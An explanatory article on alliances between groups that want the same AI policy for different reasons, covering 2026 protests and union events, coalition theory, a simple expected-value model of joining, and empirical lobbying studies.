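# Coalitions between groups that want the same AI policy for different reasons

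## What does it mean for groups to share a demand but not a reason?

A mixed-motive coalition is an alliance of groups that back the same policy for different reasons. Since 2023, debates over artificial intelligence (AI) have drawn in many groups that could form such alliances, including trade unions that fear for jobs, researchers who fear human extinction, parents, churches, populists of the left and the right, and people who live near planned data centers, which house the computers that train and run AI models. These groups sometimes push for the same rule but disagree about why it is needed. Political scientists have studied such alliances in other fields for decades, but the evidence on AI is recent and mostly American, which limits how well it applies to other countries.

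On 21 March 2026, about 200 people marched through San Francisco to the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, three of the companies that build the most capable AI models. Local television reporter Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, put the crowd at "dozens". The march was the largest AI safety protest in the United States to that date, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*; earlier ones had drawn closer to 25 people. The organisers, Stop The AI Race (2026), had a single demand, that every chief executive publicly commit to pausing development of the most advanced models if every other lab does the same. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told the marchers that the technology "threatens everybody's life".

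Less than four weeks later, on 16 April, leaders of many of the biggest US unions stood beside Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* reports a different complaint from the event. Sanders accused the richest people on Earth of wanting to replace human workers, and Shawn Fain, president of the United Auto Workers, said that a handful of billionaires wanted all the profits.

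Loosely speaking, both crowds wanted AI to slow down. But the marchers asked executives for a promise, while Sanders asked Congress for a moratorium on data centers. The union leaders with him asked for neither in the remarks Axios quotes. Liz Shuler, president of the union federation AFL-CIO, wanted guardrails and protections for people, and Fain wanted the working class to get its fair share.

### Demand, reason and frame

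A policy demand is the concrete rule or action a group asks for, including who must act. If the group asks someone else to act, it is making a new demand, even if its motive hasn't changed. In September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slower pace, Michaël Trazzi, who organised the March protest, announced another march. The March protest had asked for a voluntary promise, but this time Trazzi wanted San Francisco's mayor and board of supervisors to declare an emergency and enforce a pause within the city. Someone who marched for the first demand could reasonably have decided not to march for the second.

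The reason is why the group wants the action. The harm frame is the group's public account of what the harm is, who suffers it and what causes it. Reason and frame usually overlap, but they can differ. Understanding AI reports that Will Fithian, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, came to the March protest from his son's sixth birthday party and teared up at the thought that the boy might not survive. Other speakers that day talked about chatbots that had encouraged teenagers to kill themselves. Fithian and these speakers all focused on harm to children, but Fithian's reason for being there was still the one Soares gave.

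Politicians can give several reasons for the same demand. In March 2026, when Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced their bill to halt data-center construction, he said that AI would affect the economy, democracy, privacy, emotional well-being and "even our very survival". A unionist and an extinction researcher can each find their own worry on that list, along with something they dislike. Brian Merchant, who writes a newsletter on technology and labor, told Understanding AI that the remarks about survival had alienated some people on the labor left.

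Some people choose which protests to join by their framing as well as their demand. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, joined a San Francisco march in July because he admired its exact demand, and would not have joined one organised around the diffuse idea that AI is bad. Phil Hazelden, a British programmer who believes that AI threatens human existence, went to a protest of that looser kind in February, organised jointly by the safety group Pause AI and a left-leaning group, Pull the Plug. Afterwards he complained of a "generic lefty anti-big-tech thing" that he did not want to lend weight to. These two cases show only that a frame can repel someone who does not object to the demand.

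Groups that share a demand but not a reason agree on a specific outcome while disagreeing about the principle behind it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. A shared slogan is weaker than a shared demand. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) compared "AI safety" to "election integrity" as a term that everyone claims to support but that changes meaning with the speaker.

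### Bootleggers and Baptists

The best-known model of allies with different motives comes from the economist Bruce Yandle. In 1983 he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer-protection agency. He had noticed that businesses did not always oppose costly regulations, and that some feared economists like him would get rid of the rules. In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, he explained this using laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they shut the legal competition for a day. Regulators are also content because the laws are easy to administer.

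Sixteen years later, Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* defined the roles more clearly. The Baptists give politicians a respectable public argument. The bootleggers, who are less visible, spend part of their expected profits on the politics and are "simply in it for the money". They also benefit from the Baptists' monitoring of enforcement without paying for it. One of his cases is the protection of the northern spotted owl, which gave both environmentalists and timber owners reason to celebrate. In the early 1990s, courts and regulators closed more than five million acres of federal forest in the Pacific Northwest to logging to protect the bird. The timber company Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but lumber prices soared and its first-quarter earnings rose 81 per cent to $86.6 million.

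In AI policy, an economist could cast the unions as bootleggers. Yandle wrote that industry and labor want protection from technological change and from losses that threaten profits and jobs, and the Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, would clearly gain from a law that requires a human driver in every self-driving truck. But the union is open about wanting to prevent job losses. Peter Finn, a Teamsters vice president, told Mills Rodrigo (2025), in *How Major Labor Unions are Positioning on AI*, that the union objects when companies use technology simply to eliminate labor costs and do not share the gains. A driver who fears unemployment and a researcher who fears extinction can both be sincere about the reasons they give in public.

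Yandle's model therefore applies only when one partner's main stake is profit from the rule and the other's moral argument gives that partner cover. Some critics of AI think this is such a case, and dismiss talk of extinction as part of an industry hype campaign. When both partners are sincere, neither is hiding a profit motive, and they are more likely to clash because each thinks the other has misunderstood the problem.

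Yandle's observation that allies who agree on a headline demand may want different details does apply to sincere partners. Bootleggers favour limits on Sunday alcohol sales but would never favour limits on Sunday drinking. Something similar happened in North Carolina, where a developer withdrew a data-center project in Matthews after local opposition and then proposed a similar one a hundred miles to the north. The withdrawal was a victory for Matthews residents worried about the view or their electricity bills, but it did not help anyone who fears what the computers inside will eventually run.

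### Three layers of belief

The Advocacy Coalition Framework, which Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith first published in 1988, is a more general theory in political science of who allies with whom. It concerns the specialists (officials, lobbyists, researchers, journalists) who contend over one area of policy for a decade or more. In a chapter of *Theories of the Policy Process* (2007), Sabatier and Christopher Weible arrange these specialists' beliefs in three layers.

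Deep core beliefs are the most general. They are assumptions about human nature, the priority of liberty or equality, whose welfare matters, and the proper roles of government and markets. People acquire them largely in childhood and seldom give them up. Policy core beliefs apply these convictions to a whole policy area, and include views on how serious its problems are and what causes them. They too are very hard to change. Secondary beliefs deal with narrower matters, such as the detailed rules of one programme or conditions in one locality, and evidence can shift them more easily. Around Lake Tahoe, for instance, people who want to develop land and people who want to preserve it have opposing policy core beliefs, but might still agree to restrict building on steep slopes where erosion is severe.

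The political scientists Sabatier and Weible expect people to look for allies who share their policy core beliefs. Such partners trust one another and are willing to share burdens fairly, so working together takes little effort. They also tend to see their opponents as more wicked and more powerful than they are, which Sabatier and Weible call the devil shift, and the fear of losing to such people pushes them closer together. Partners who agree on a single measure but not on the reasons for it have less trust and shared fear to hold them together. They must bargain again whenever someone amends the measure, and once it passes or fails they may have no further reason to work together.

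Alliances between groups that share a demand but not a reason are usually expected not to last. Satoh, Gronow and colleagues (2025), in *Coalition Opportunity Structures and Advocacy Coordination in Consensus and Majoritarian Democracies*, write that "coalitions of convenience", whose members differ in beliefs and goals, are "likely to be short-lived", and the Public Welfare Foundation (2025) describes them in the same way. For Satoh and colleagues this is a starting assumption; they tested who coordinates with whom on climate policy in nine countries. The more a country's institutions concentrate power in a single majority, rather than requiring broad agreement, the more its policy actors worked with others who shared their beliefs. This is good evidence about how groups choose partners, but not about how long a mixed partnership lasts. The United States also complicates the comparison,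 because its strong federalism keeps it from fitting the majoritarian type.

The framework leaves more room for mixed motives than the forecast suggests. Sabatier and Weible count preferences about what government ought to do as policy core beliefs, and they think these might be "the stickiest glue" in a coalition. In California, commercial and recreational fishers both opposed new marine protected areas. They split into two subgroups with different patterns of cooperation because they disagreed about what was causing the problem, but Sabatier and Weible still treat them as one coalition. So groups that share a demand can be on the same side even if they disagree about the cause of a problem, though they won't necessarily work together.

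In *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems*, Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025) point out that people's beliefs are still fluid in a new policy field, where no policy is in place and jurisdiction is unsettled. They expect cooperation across belief groups in such fields to be at least as strong as cooperation within them, and they note from earlier studies that a shared opponent can bring people together. American AI policy has several features of a new field, including an open dispute over whether federal law should override state laws on AI. If it counts as one, alliances of convenience are to be expected at this stage, and their existence is weak evidence about how they will end.

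### Who wants what in the AI debate

Several writers have divided the AI debate into camps. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) separates, among others, the "safetyists", who fear catastrophe, from the AI ethics camp, which wants attention on harms that AI already causes. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, distinguishes right-wing "MAGA populists" from left-leaning "AI populists", who object to who controls AI rather than to the technology itself. Jasmine Sun, in a June interview with Qureshi (2026), likewise describes AI populists as people who see AI as another case of corporate elites concentrating power at everyone else's expense. These categories are simplifications, and many people would belong in more than one row of the table below. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, reject the common division of AI's critics into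 an "ethics" and an "alignment" camp as a false binary.

| Group | Main fear | Preferred demand | Example | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unions | Job loss, surveillance, worse working conditions | Guardrails and a say for workers in how employers use AI | AFL-CIO | Mills Rodrigo |
| Extinction-focused researchers and campaigners | AI that escapes human control and kills everyone | A pause in developing the most advanced models | Stop the AI Race | Understanding AI |
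| AI ethics researchers | Bias, mass surveillance, exploited workers, concentrated corporate power | Accountability for present harms | Timnit Gebru, former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team | Texas Public Radio |
| Parents and child-safety advocates | Chatbots that harm teenagers' mental health or show them unsuitable content | Protections for minors | 44 state attorneys general who endorsed a 2024 bill on AI and child exploitation | Understanding AI |
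| Faith groups | Threats to traditional social and religious values | No single agreed demand | Tucker Carlson, a broadcaster who voices this fear | Texas Public Radio |
| Right-wing populists | Job loss, the political power of tech companies, harm to children | Slower development, a national regulator, no US AI technology for China | Steve Bannon, former strategist to Donald Trump | Texas Public Radio |
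| Left-wing populists | Billionaires who take the gains and control the technology | A halt to data centers and a pause until safety rules exist | Bernie Sanders | Texas Public Radio |
| Data-center opponents | Water use, electricity bills, loss of rural character | No new data center here, or a delay | Residents of Howell Township, Michigan | Understanding AI |

The demands coincide most clearly over data centers, where left-wing and right-wing populists side with local residents. In November 2026, by Gage's count, voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. Unions are less united. The president of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers has called the surge in power demand from AI and electrification a "historic opportunity" for his union to grow.

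On other questions, groups agree on some bills and not on others. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, went on strike in 2023 partly to control digital copies of its members, and a year later it endorsed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, notes that Bannon and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren once took the same side on an AI bill. But many unions do not want to stop AI development. The American Federation of Teachers, whose president spoke at the April event with Sanders, has a partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, which are putting $23 million over five years into AI training for teachers. Merchant doubted that the head of the AFL-CIO could say clearly what the federation wanted from AI policy. Some in the AI ethics camp think the campaign against extinction distracts from the harms they study, so a pause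 that its sponsors justify only by the risk of extinction offers them little.

The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* says that populists of left and right "agree on little else but that AI should be reined in". They also differ on how to do it. In September 2026, Sanders and Bannon both called for restrictions on AI at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference in Washington. Sanders wanted an immediate pause, a permanent ban on AI more intelligent than humans in all domains, and a treaty with China to avoid an arms race. Bannon wanted development to slow down and China to lose all access to American AI.

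## Why do such groups join forces, and does it help them win?

Sanders and Bannon could speak at the same conference without either changing what he wanted. Backing the same bill would be harder, because at least one would probably have to settle for less than his full demand, and both would have to explain the partnership to their supporters. Whether that is worth doing depends largely on how much the partner improves the chance of winning.

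### A model of the decision

Suppose that a group values its full demand at V. Campaigning alone, it wins with probability p0, so on average it can expect p0 × V. With a partner it wins with probability p1, which is usually higher, but working together has an extra cost, c, in money, time and reputation. The partners may also have to agree on a compromise, which is worth V′ to the group. The group does better by joining only if:

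p1 × V′ − c > p0 × V

The numbers below are illustrative.

| Choice | Value of a win | Chance of winning | Extra cost | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign alone for the full demand | 100 | 0.20 | 0 | 20 |
| Join a partner for the full demand | 100 | 0.35 | 10 | 25 |
| Join a partner for a compromise | 70 | 0.35 | 10 | 14.5 |
| Break-even compromise | about 86 | 0.35 | 10 | 20 |

The group should join if it can keep its full demand. If the partner insists on the compromise worth 70, the group should stay out, even though joining would nearly double its chance of winning something. The break-even point is (20 + 10) ÷ 0.35, or about 86, so joining is worthwhile only if the group gives up less than roughly a seventh of what it wants.

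A safety organisation might want a pause in developing the most advanced models, while a union wants companies to consult workers before introducing AI. They could write a joint bill that keeps the consultation requirement but replaces the pause with a duty to report dangerous incidents. The union would lose nothing, but the safety organisation might value the bill at well under 70, and would then reject it unless it was much more likely to pass.

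A milder bill is often more likely to pass because it provokes less opposition. Joining for a compromise worth 70 makes sense only if p1, the coalition's chance of winning, exceeds 0.43, a little over twice the group's chance alone. Strong opponents can also make the compromise worthwhile. If they cut the chance of winning to 0.05 alone and 0.25 together, joining for the compromise is worth 7.5, while campaigning alone is worth 5. This fits political scientist Marie Hojnacki's 1997 finding, cited in Dwidar's *Power to the Partner* (2022), that groups gain more from a coalition, and are more likely to join one, when their opponents are strong.

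The decision is simpler for a blocking coalition, whose only shared aim is to stop a proposal. Its members don't have to agree on what should happen instead, so V′ can stay equal to V. In the example, raising the chance of success from 0.20 to 0.35 is then worth 15, more than the cost of 10.

### What goes into the costs and benefits

Some political scientists think the drawbacks of coalitions are serious enough to make groups unlikely to form them. As Dwidar explains their view, an interest group needs autonomy to survive, and working with others threatens that autonomy. Groups depend on members and donors, who want to see what the group itself has achieved. The risk to a group's reputation is probably higher when its partners give different reasons for the same demand, because its supporters may object to those reasons. Hazelden's complaint about lending weight to a cause he didn't believe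 in is a small example.

The benefits are largest for groups that can do little alone. Dwidar cites figures showing that fewer than 30 per cent of American social and economic justice groups have legal staff and 25 per cent have lobbyists, compared with 50 and 54 per cent of mainstream interest groups, respectively. Robin Phinney argues in *Strange Bedfellows* (2017) that advocates for the poor make up for such shortages by working with diverse partners. Her main case is the years before the US welfare reform of 1996, when coalitions let these groups pool different kinds of resources and pass information to policymakers.

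A weak group may have less control over the compromise than it expected. In Convergence's *Winning Coalitions Have the Right Kinds of Differences*, Dwidar writes that organisations with more resources and legitimacy are more likely to lead a coalition and have more power over its decisions. Poorer partners can be left out of discussions on key issues. In the model, V′ falls after the group has joined and paid part of the cost.

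Party loyalty also affects how hard it is for groups to join forces. The Monkey Cage's *Interest Groups and Strange Bedfellows* (2009) describes Matt Grossmann and Casey Dominguez's finding that interest groups formed two party camps in elections but not in debates over legislation. Groups can support the same policy for different reasons, so they have more possible partners on a bill than in an election. This may be changing. *Counterproductive interest group polarization* (Grossmann, 2025) discusses Jesse Crosson's finding that groups increasingly take positions outside their expertise to keep their party's coalition united. A left-wing group that joins Bannon's supporters on AI would have to resist the pressure to stay united with its party's coalition.

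The model covers only a single bill, but a partner that grows stronger through the coalition can use its strength elsewhere, which a group focused on that bill could overlook. People worried about AI risk raised this in two online discussions about unions for AI workers. In *Unions for AI safety?*, a commenter said that a union might be slightly more cautious than management but less cautious than policymakers, so its lobbying could do net harm. In *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?*, another commenter expected such unions to want their employers to commercialise AI aggressively, and compared them to police and fossil-fuel unions. These are opinions with little evidence behind them, and others in both discussions disagreed.

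Coalitions can also have benefits beyond the bill. According to *Power in a Union*, partnerships between groups with few earlier ties can change which actors, issues and ideas seem to belong together in politics. A safety organisation might accept a poor compromise with a union if it expected such a change to help later.

### Separate concessions

A partner that has joined can still leave if opponents offer it a separate concession, which is something that satisfies that one partner so that it leaves the coalition. For example, a partner might value the win at 60 and have only a 0.10 chance of winning alone. It can expect 6 alone and 0.35 × 60 − 10, or 11, in the coalition, so it joins. If opponents of the bill then offer it something worth 12, with certainty, to drop out, it does better by accepting, although 12 is only a fifth of what a win would be worth.

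The calculation assumes that the partner has not yet spent the money or taken the criticism from its supporters, which together count as a loss of 10. If it already has, staying is worth 21, and an offer of 12 is too low. Opponents therefore have a reason to make their offer early. A coalition that gets its members to commit staff, money and public statements at the start should be harder to split.

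The opponents can often offer a partner more to leave than the remaining partners can offer it to stay. Suppose the opponents would lose 200 if the bill passed, and the partner's departure would cut the chance of passage from 0.35 to 0.20. The departure is then worth 30 to them. The first group gains only 5 from having the partner, because it expects 25 in the coalition and 20 alone. It could rewrite the bill to give the partner up to 5 more, which would make staying worth 16 to the partner, but the opponents could still outbid it.

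When groups want the same policy for different reasons, opponents can try to divide them by offering something that matters to one partner and is easy to concede. A guarantee of human drivers in self-driving trucks, for example, would matter to the Teamsters but do nothing for a researcher who fears extinction. Companies could agree to it and still develop more advanced models. The environmental side agreement to NAFTA, the North American free-trade treaty, was an offer of this general kind, as was the compromise on state AI laws that Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz negotiated in 2025. Groups that share a reason are harder to divide, because a concession that satisfies one will probably satisfy the others too.

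### Why legislators might notice who the allies are

So far we have assumed that p1 is higher than p0. It might be higher because partners add money, staff and contacts, and also because legislators learn something about the bill from an unusual mix of supporters.

In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, Geoffrey Lorenz, a political scientist who studies lobbying in the US Congress, explains why a varied coalition can help a bill win a committee chair's attention. Most bills never get past a committee, and a committee has time for only a few. Its chair wants to spend that time on bills that can pass, but can't easily tell which ones can. Supporters from many industries and causes have connections to many districts and can approach many legislators, so the chair can take their support as an early sign that the bill will survive later stages. Ten organisations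 from the same industry would give a weaker sign, since they might all appeal to the same few members.

Assembling supporters who have little in common also takes more effort. *Information collusion in lobbying coalitions* (Dodyk, 2024) reviews several scholars who argue that this makes the supporters' agreement more informative, because they would not have gone to the trouble for a bad policy. Heaney and Leifeld suggest in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions* that members may put more into a coalition if they see support from both parties as a sign that it will succeed.

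Dodyk himself is less sure that policymakers should trust the signal. In his model, two groups want somewhat different policies, and each can spend resources investigating whether a proposal is good. The policymaker cares only about quality and keeps the alternative, such as the status quo, unless the evidence for a change is strong enough. In one numerical example, a proposal starts with a 25 per cent chance of being good. One favourable finding raises this to 60 per cent, and two raise it to about 87 per cent.

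If the alternative is strong, say with a 70 per cent chance of being good, the groups need two favourable findings. They can divide the work, with the second group investigating only if the first finds something favourable. The coalition saves effort, and it can make lobbying possible where neither group would have lobbied alone. The further apart the groups' preferences are, the more moderate a policy the proposing group has to offer to keep the other interested. Beyond a certain distance, no compromise is good enough for both, and they don't lobby at all. As in the simple model above, Dodyk assumes that each group joins only if it does at least as well in the coalition as it would outside.

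If the alternative is weak, a single favourable finding can be enough to persuade a policymaker. Groups that lobby separately then compete, which pushes them to reveal what they know. In a coalition, they can show the favourable finding and keep quiet about an unfavourable one. The policymaker can't tell whether they hid bad news or never looked for it. On average, coalitions formed to do this leave the policymaker with worse policies. For example, a union and a safety organisation that backed the same AI bill could each have doubts about it and agree not to mention them. A legislator would see broad support, and might learn less than if the two had argued in public.

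### What the studies found

Researchers first asked whether groups that lobby in coalitions win more often than groups that lobby alone. Dwidar lists four studies, published between 1993 and 2006, that found either no connection between lobbying in a coalition and winning or a negative one. She also lists five from 2007 to 2019 that found a positive connection, though some found it only for coalitions with certain characteristics. Much of the later work therefore compares coalitions with one another.

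In *When Diversity Works*, Junk (2019) studied 122 coalitions on 50 political issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. She examined whether coalitions with more diverse members, such as business associations alongside non-governmental organisations, got more of the policies they wanted. More diverse coalitions had significantly more success on salient issues, meaning those that many lobbyists were working on, but less success on issues with little lobbying.

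Junk's explanation is that when an issue attracts many lobbyists, policymakers worry more about the political consequences of a decision that lacks broad support, so they pay more attention to an unusual alliance. She adds that outside pressure gives the allies a stronger incentive to settle their differences and work efficiently. On an obscure issue, both effects are weaker, but cooperating with unlike partners is still difficult. If her result carries over to AI in the United States, a mixed coalition should do better on a heavily lobbied question, such as whether federal law should override state AI laws, than on a technical reporting rule that few groups pay attention to.

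The largest of these studies of legislation is Lorenz's dissertation, *Prioritized Interests* (2017), which he later developed into a journal article. He analysed 4,757 bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014, using public positions collected by the non-profit MapLight. He sorted supporters and opponents into 430 industries and causes and counted how many different ones were on each side, so three drug companies supporting a bill count as one interest. His measure of net interest diversity is the number of interests supporting a bill minus the number opposing it, and he compared this with whether a committee took the bill up.

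Lorenz compared bills one standard deviation below the average in net diversity with bills one standard deviation above it, a difference of about 18 interests. The bills with more diverse support had a "9.3% increase" in the probability of committee consideration, which his coefficients suggest means percentage points. The same comparison for the net number of supporting organisations showed a 10.8 per cent decrease. Where supporters already outnumber opponents, his estimates imply that adding an organisation from a new interest raises the odds of consideration by about 2 per cent, while adding one from an interest already represented among them lowers the odds by about 1 per cent. Campaign contributions had no reliable association with the outcome.

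These effects are modest. In the worked example, the partner raised the chance of winning by 15 percentage points. If it raised the chance by only 9.3 points, joining for the full demand would be worth 19.3, slightly less than the 20 from campaigning alone. Lorenz's figure is also for about 18 more interests rather than one partner, and for getting a bill through the first stage rather than into law.

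Lorenz found the association for bills from the majority party and in periods of divided government, when no single party held the House, the Senate and the White House. He found no reliable association for the 789 bills from periods of unified government. He thinks a sign of broad support is more useful when power is divided because a bill then has to satisfy a wider range of people. Republicans have controlled both chambers and the White House since January 2025, so this evidence suggests that a mixed coalition for an AI bill has had less to gain in Congress than it would have under divided government.

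He gives two examples in his article for LegBranch. The Republican health-care bill of 2017 failed, and the groups opposing it represented much more diverse interests than its supporters did. The Republican tax bill passed that same year, although its opponents outnumbered its supporters, who were more diverse. Both examples fit his argument, but he already knew the results when he chose them.

Federal agencies write the detailed rules that put a law into practice. An agency publishes a draft rule, invites public comments, and must review them before it issues the final version. According to Dodyk's summary, Nelson and Yackee found in 2012 that coalitions had influence at this stage when their members showed a consensus and some of them could supply technical information. Allies who support a policy for different reasons may find it harder to reach consensus if, as Yandle observed, they want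 different details.

In *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, Dwidar (2021) examined comments that organisations co-signed on nearly 350 rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions of different types of organisation. They did not favour coalitions for being bipartisan, nor did they favour business-dominated coalitions. An alliance of left-wing and right-wing populists against AI companies might therefore gain no influence with an agency just from being bipartisan. In *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking*, Dwidar studied groups lobbying for people who face more than one kind of disadvantage. Working in a coalition did not by itself predict influence, but organisational diversity and financial capacity did.

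For her book, Dwidar used plagiarism-detection software to measure how much of a comment's language appeared in the final rule. This method is practical for thousands of comments, but it can overstate a coalition's influence if the agency had already planned similar wording. It can also miss a coalition that persuaded the agency to drop a provision.

Convergence describes her more recent findings from about 1,700 coalitions working for social, racial and economic justice. Those with diverse members did significantly better than homogeneous coalitions and organisations working alone. Clear rules on membership, leadership and decisions were also associated with success. About 45 per cent of the coalitions were informal arrangements that might come together only once or a handful of times, and these tended to do worse. Groups that agree on one AI bill and little else will often form this kind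 of coalition, so they may have the diversity associated with success but lack the structure.

### Why the correlation is hard to read

Groups choose which coalitions to join, and they may prefer fights they expect to win. That would produce a correlation between diverse coalitions and winning even if the coalitions had no effect. Suppose there are 100 easy bills, of which 60 per cent pass, and 100 hard bills, of which 10 per cent pass. Diverse coalitions form behind 80 of the easy bills and 20 of the hard ones, but have no effect on whether they pass. Then 50 per cent of the bills with a diverse coalition pass, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. Someone who saw only these totals would think that diversity had raised the pass rate by 30 percentage points.

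The bias can also make coalitions look less effective than they are. If groups turn to unusual partners mainly when their opponents are strong, as Hojnacki's finding suggests, coalitions will often form behind bills that are likely to fail. Even coalitions that help could then appear to have no effect or to do harm, which may explain some of the early negative results.

Lorenz tried to deal with several of these problems. Phinney had found that diverse coalitions tend to form when an issue is salient, when its consequences are uncertain, and when the two sides are closely matched. Lorenz controlled for the total number of groups lobbying on each bill and how evenly they were divided, but found no good measure of uncertainty. He also controlled for the sponsor's party and committee membership, and the number of cosponsors. He thought it unlikely that cause and effect were reversed, with a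 bill's progress attracting new kinds of supporters, but he acknowledged that some other factor could influence both the coalition and the committee.

An experiment can avoid the problem because the researcher decides which coalition supports which proposal. *Lobbying Influence and Agenda Setting in Congress* (2013) describes one in which congressional staff in Washington took part in a simulation of lobbying on health policy. The experiment varied the interest groups' credibility to test whether busy staff judge a coalition more by its credibility than by its claims. This idea is close to the signalling argument, though a credible coalition is not necessarily diverse.

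Selection affects the evidence in another way, because a coalition appears in the data only if its members thought it worth joining. The group in the worked example that turned down a compromise worth 70 would not appear. The studies therefore mostly describe partners who could agree without giving up much, and provide little evidence about what would happen if groups with more distant aims compromised. Many coalitions are also small. Newmark and Nownes (2025), in *Interest Group Coalitions in the States*, surveyed more than 2,000 lobbyists across all 50 US states and found that coalitions tended to have ten groups or fewer, so a national alliance of unions, churches, parents and safety researchers would be unusual.

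Having diverse members is also different from having diverse reasons. MapLight considered why an organisation lobbied on a bill when assigning its interest category, so Lorenz's measure is closer to motive than a plain list of industries. Even so, an insurer, a doctors' association and a consumer group could oppose a health bill for the same reason and still count as three interests. In 2018, environmental justice groups and oil-industry associations campaigned together against changes to a federal rule on gasoline with 15 per cent ethanol, and won. That alliance is a much closer parallel to unions and extinction researchers backing the same AI bill, but it would score only two on Lorenz's scale if all its members fell into those two categories.

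## How do allies word a demand that each supports for its own reasons?

Groups that campaign together soon need a text they can all sign. A coalition that opposes a proposal only has to name it, but allies who want a new rule have to describe it, and may discover as they write that they meant different things. One answer is what Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on a result without agreeing on the reasons for it. He took the idea from the way judges and lawyers settle cases.

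### Agreement without a shared principle

Sunstein (1995) argued in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that people in legal disputes try to agree on a result and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, with no more theory than the case requires. If they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. For example, two judges might both rule that a factory cannot fire a worker for reporting a faulty machine. One believes in workers' rights and the other wants fewer accidents, but both can sign an opinion that such firings would discourage reporting. Sunstein thought that such agreements make society more stable and let people who differ deeply show each other respect. In his lectures on *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, he extended the idea from courts to democratic discussion.

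People can also agree on an abstraction while disputing what it means in practice. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, gives freedom of speech and equality under the law as examples. He thinks agreement on such abstractions is crucial for writing a constitution, and agreement on particular doctrines and practices is crucial for living under one. "AI should serve humanity" is a similar abstraction, whereas a requirement to test chatbots before release is a particular practice that legislators can vote on.

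The philosopher John Rawls described a related idea, the overlapping consensus, in which people with apparently inconsistent moral or religious doctrines accept the same principles of justice, which each may justify from their own doctrine. Rawls's citizens have to share principles because he was concerned with the basic terms on which they live together, whereas Sunstein's judges need only agree on a verdict and a modest reason for it. An alliance between a union and a safety organisation on a single bill is usually closer to Sunstein's model, since the two may have few principles in common.

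### A proposal for AI researchers

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea to the split between AI policy researchers who concentrated on near-term problems, such as biased algorithms, and those who concentrated on long-term dangers from much more capable systems. They thought that people might be exaggerating the split, and that even deep differences need not stop the two groups from backing the same policies. They proposed that researchers set a theoretical disagreement aside when it looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. They counted a disagreement as intractable if nobody seems likely to settle it soon or if people lack the time to reason it through.

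Stix and Maas give the example of caution in publishing AI research. Some researchers want it because criminals could exploit a new language model, and others because open development could become dangerous once systems are far more advanced. Both reasons support the same precautions. Stix and Maas also suggest policies against AI-enabled disinformation and rules on military AI, an issue on which people from both groups had already campaigned together.

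Stix and Maas's historical evidence is thin. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems largely agreed on concrete goals and built links with policymakers and Soviet colleagues, which helped prepare the way for the 1972 ABM Treaty. Nanotechnology researchers may have lost influence after a public quarrel in 2003 left people with a caricature of the field. These short examples about experts do not establish how much unity or division mattered. Stix and Maas also assume that a community influences policy more as a united front, but the lobbying studies support that only for some issues and some kinds of coalition.

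Supporters of agreeing on a policy without settling the reasons for it acknowledge that the approach has weaknesses. Partners who never examine their disagreement do not know where their agreement ends, so it may break down suddenly over the next question. The agreement is also a stopgap. Two groups that settle quickly on one policy may cut short a conversation that would have led both to prefer another. The approach also depends on a judgment that the problem is urgent and the disagreement intractable, which other people may dispute.

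Vagueness is the weakness that matters most for campaigners. Partners may think they have agreed on a policy when they have only agreed on a value, such as responsible AI development. Stix and Maas call this a "worst-of-both-worlds scenario", because the partners stop discussing their differences openly and still get no usable policy. Stix and Maas advise allies to stay close to concrete goals that someone can act on.

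### A reason without a demand

Three public statements on AI, all with unusually mixed lists of signatories, differ in how closely they follow that advice.

| | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Prohibit the development of superintelligence until two conditions hold | More than 30 principles, including a similar prohibition |
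| Reasons | Extinction | A list in a separate paragraph, with extinction last | A list in the preamble, without extinction |
| Main signatories | AI scientists, heads of AI companies, other academics | AI scientists, religious leaders, celebrities, political figures of left and right | Unions, faith groups, parents' groups, political figures of left and right, AI scientists |
| Left open | What "global priority" requires, and of whom | Who imposes the ban, and what counts as consensus or public support | The same questions, and others such as which systems are "powerful" |

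The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is one sentence long. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center, a US non-profit, published it on 30 May 2023 with the signatures of more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers, according to Roose's *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023).

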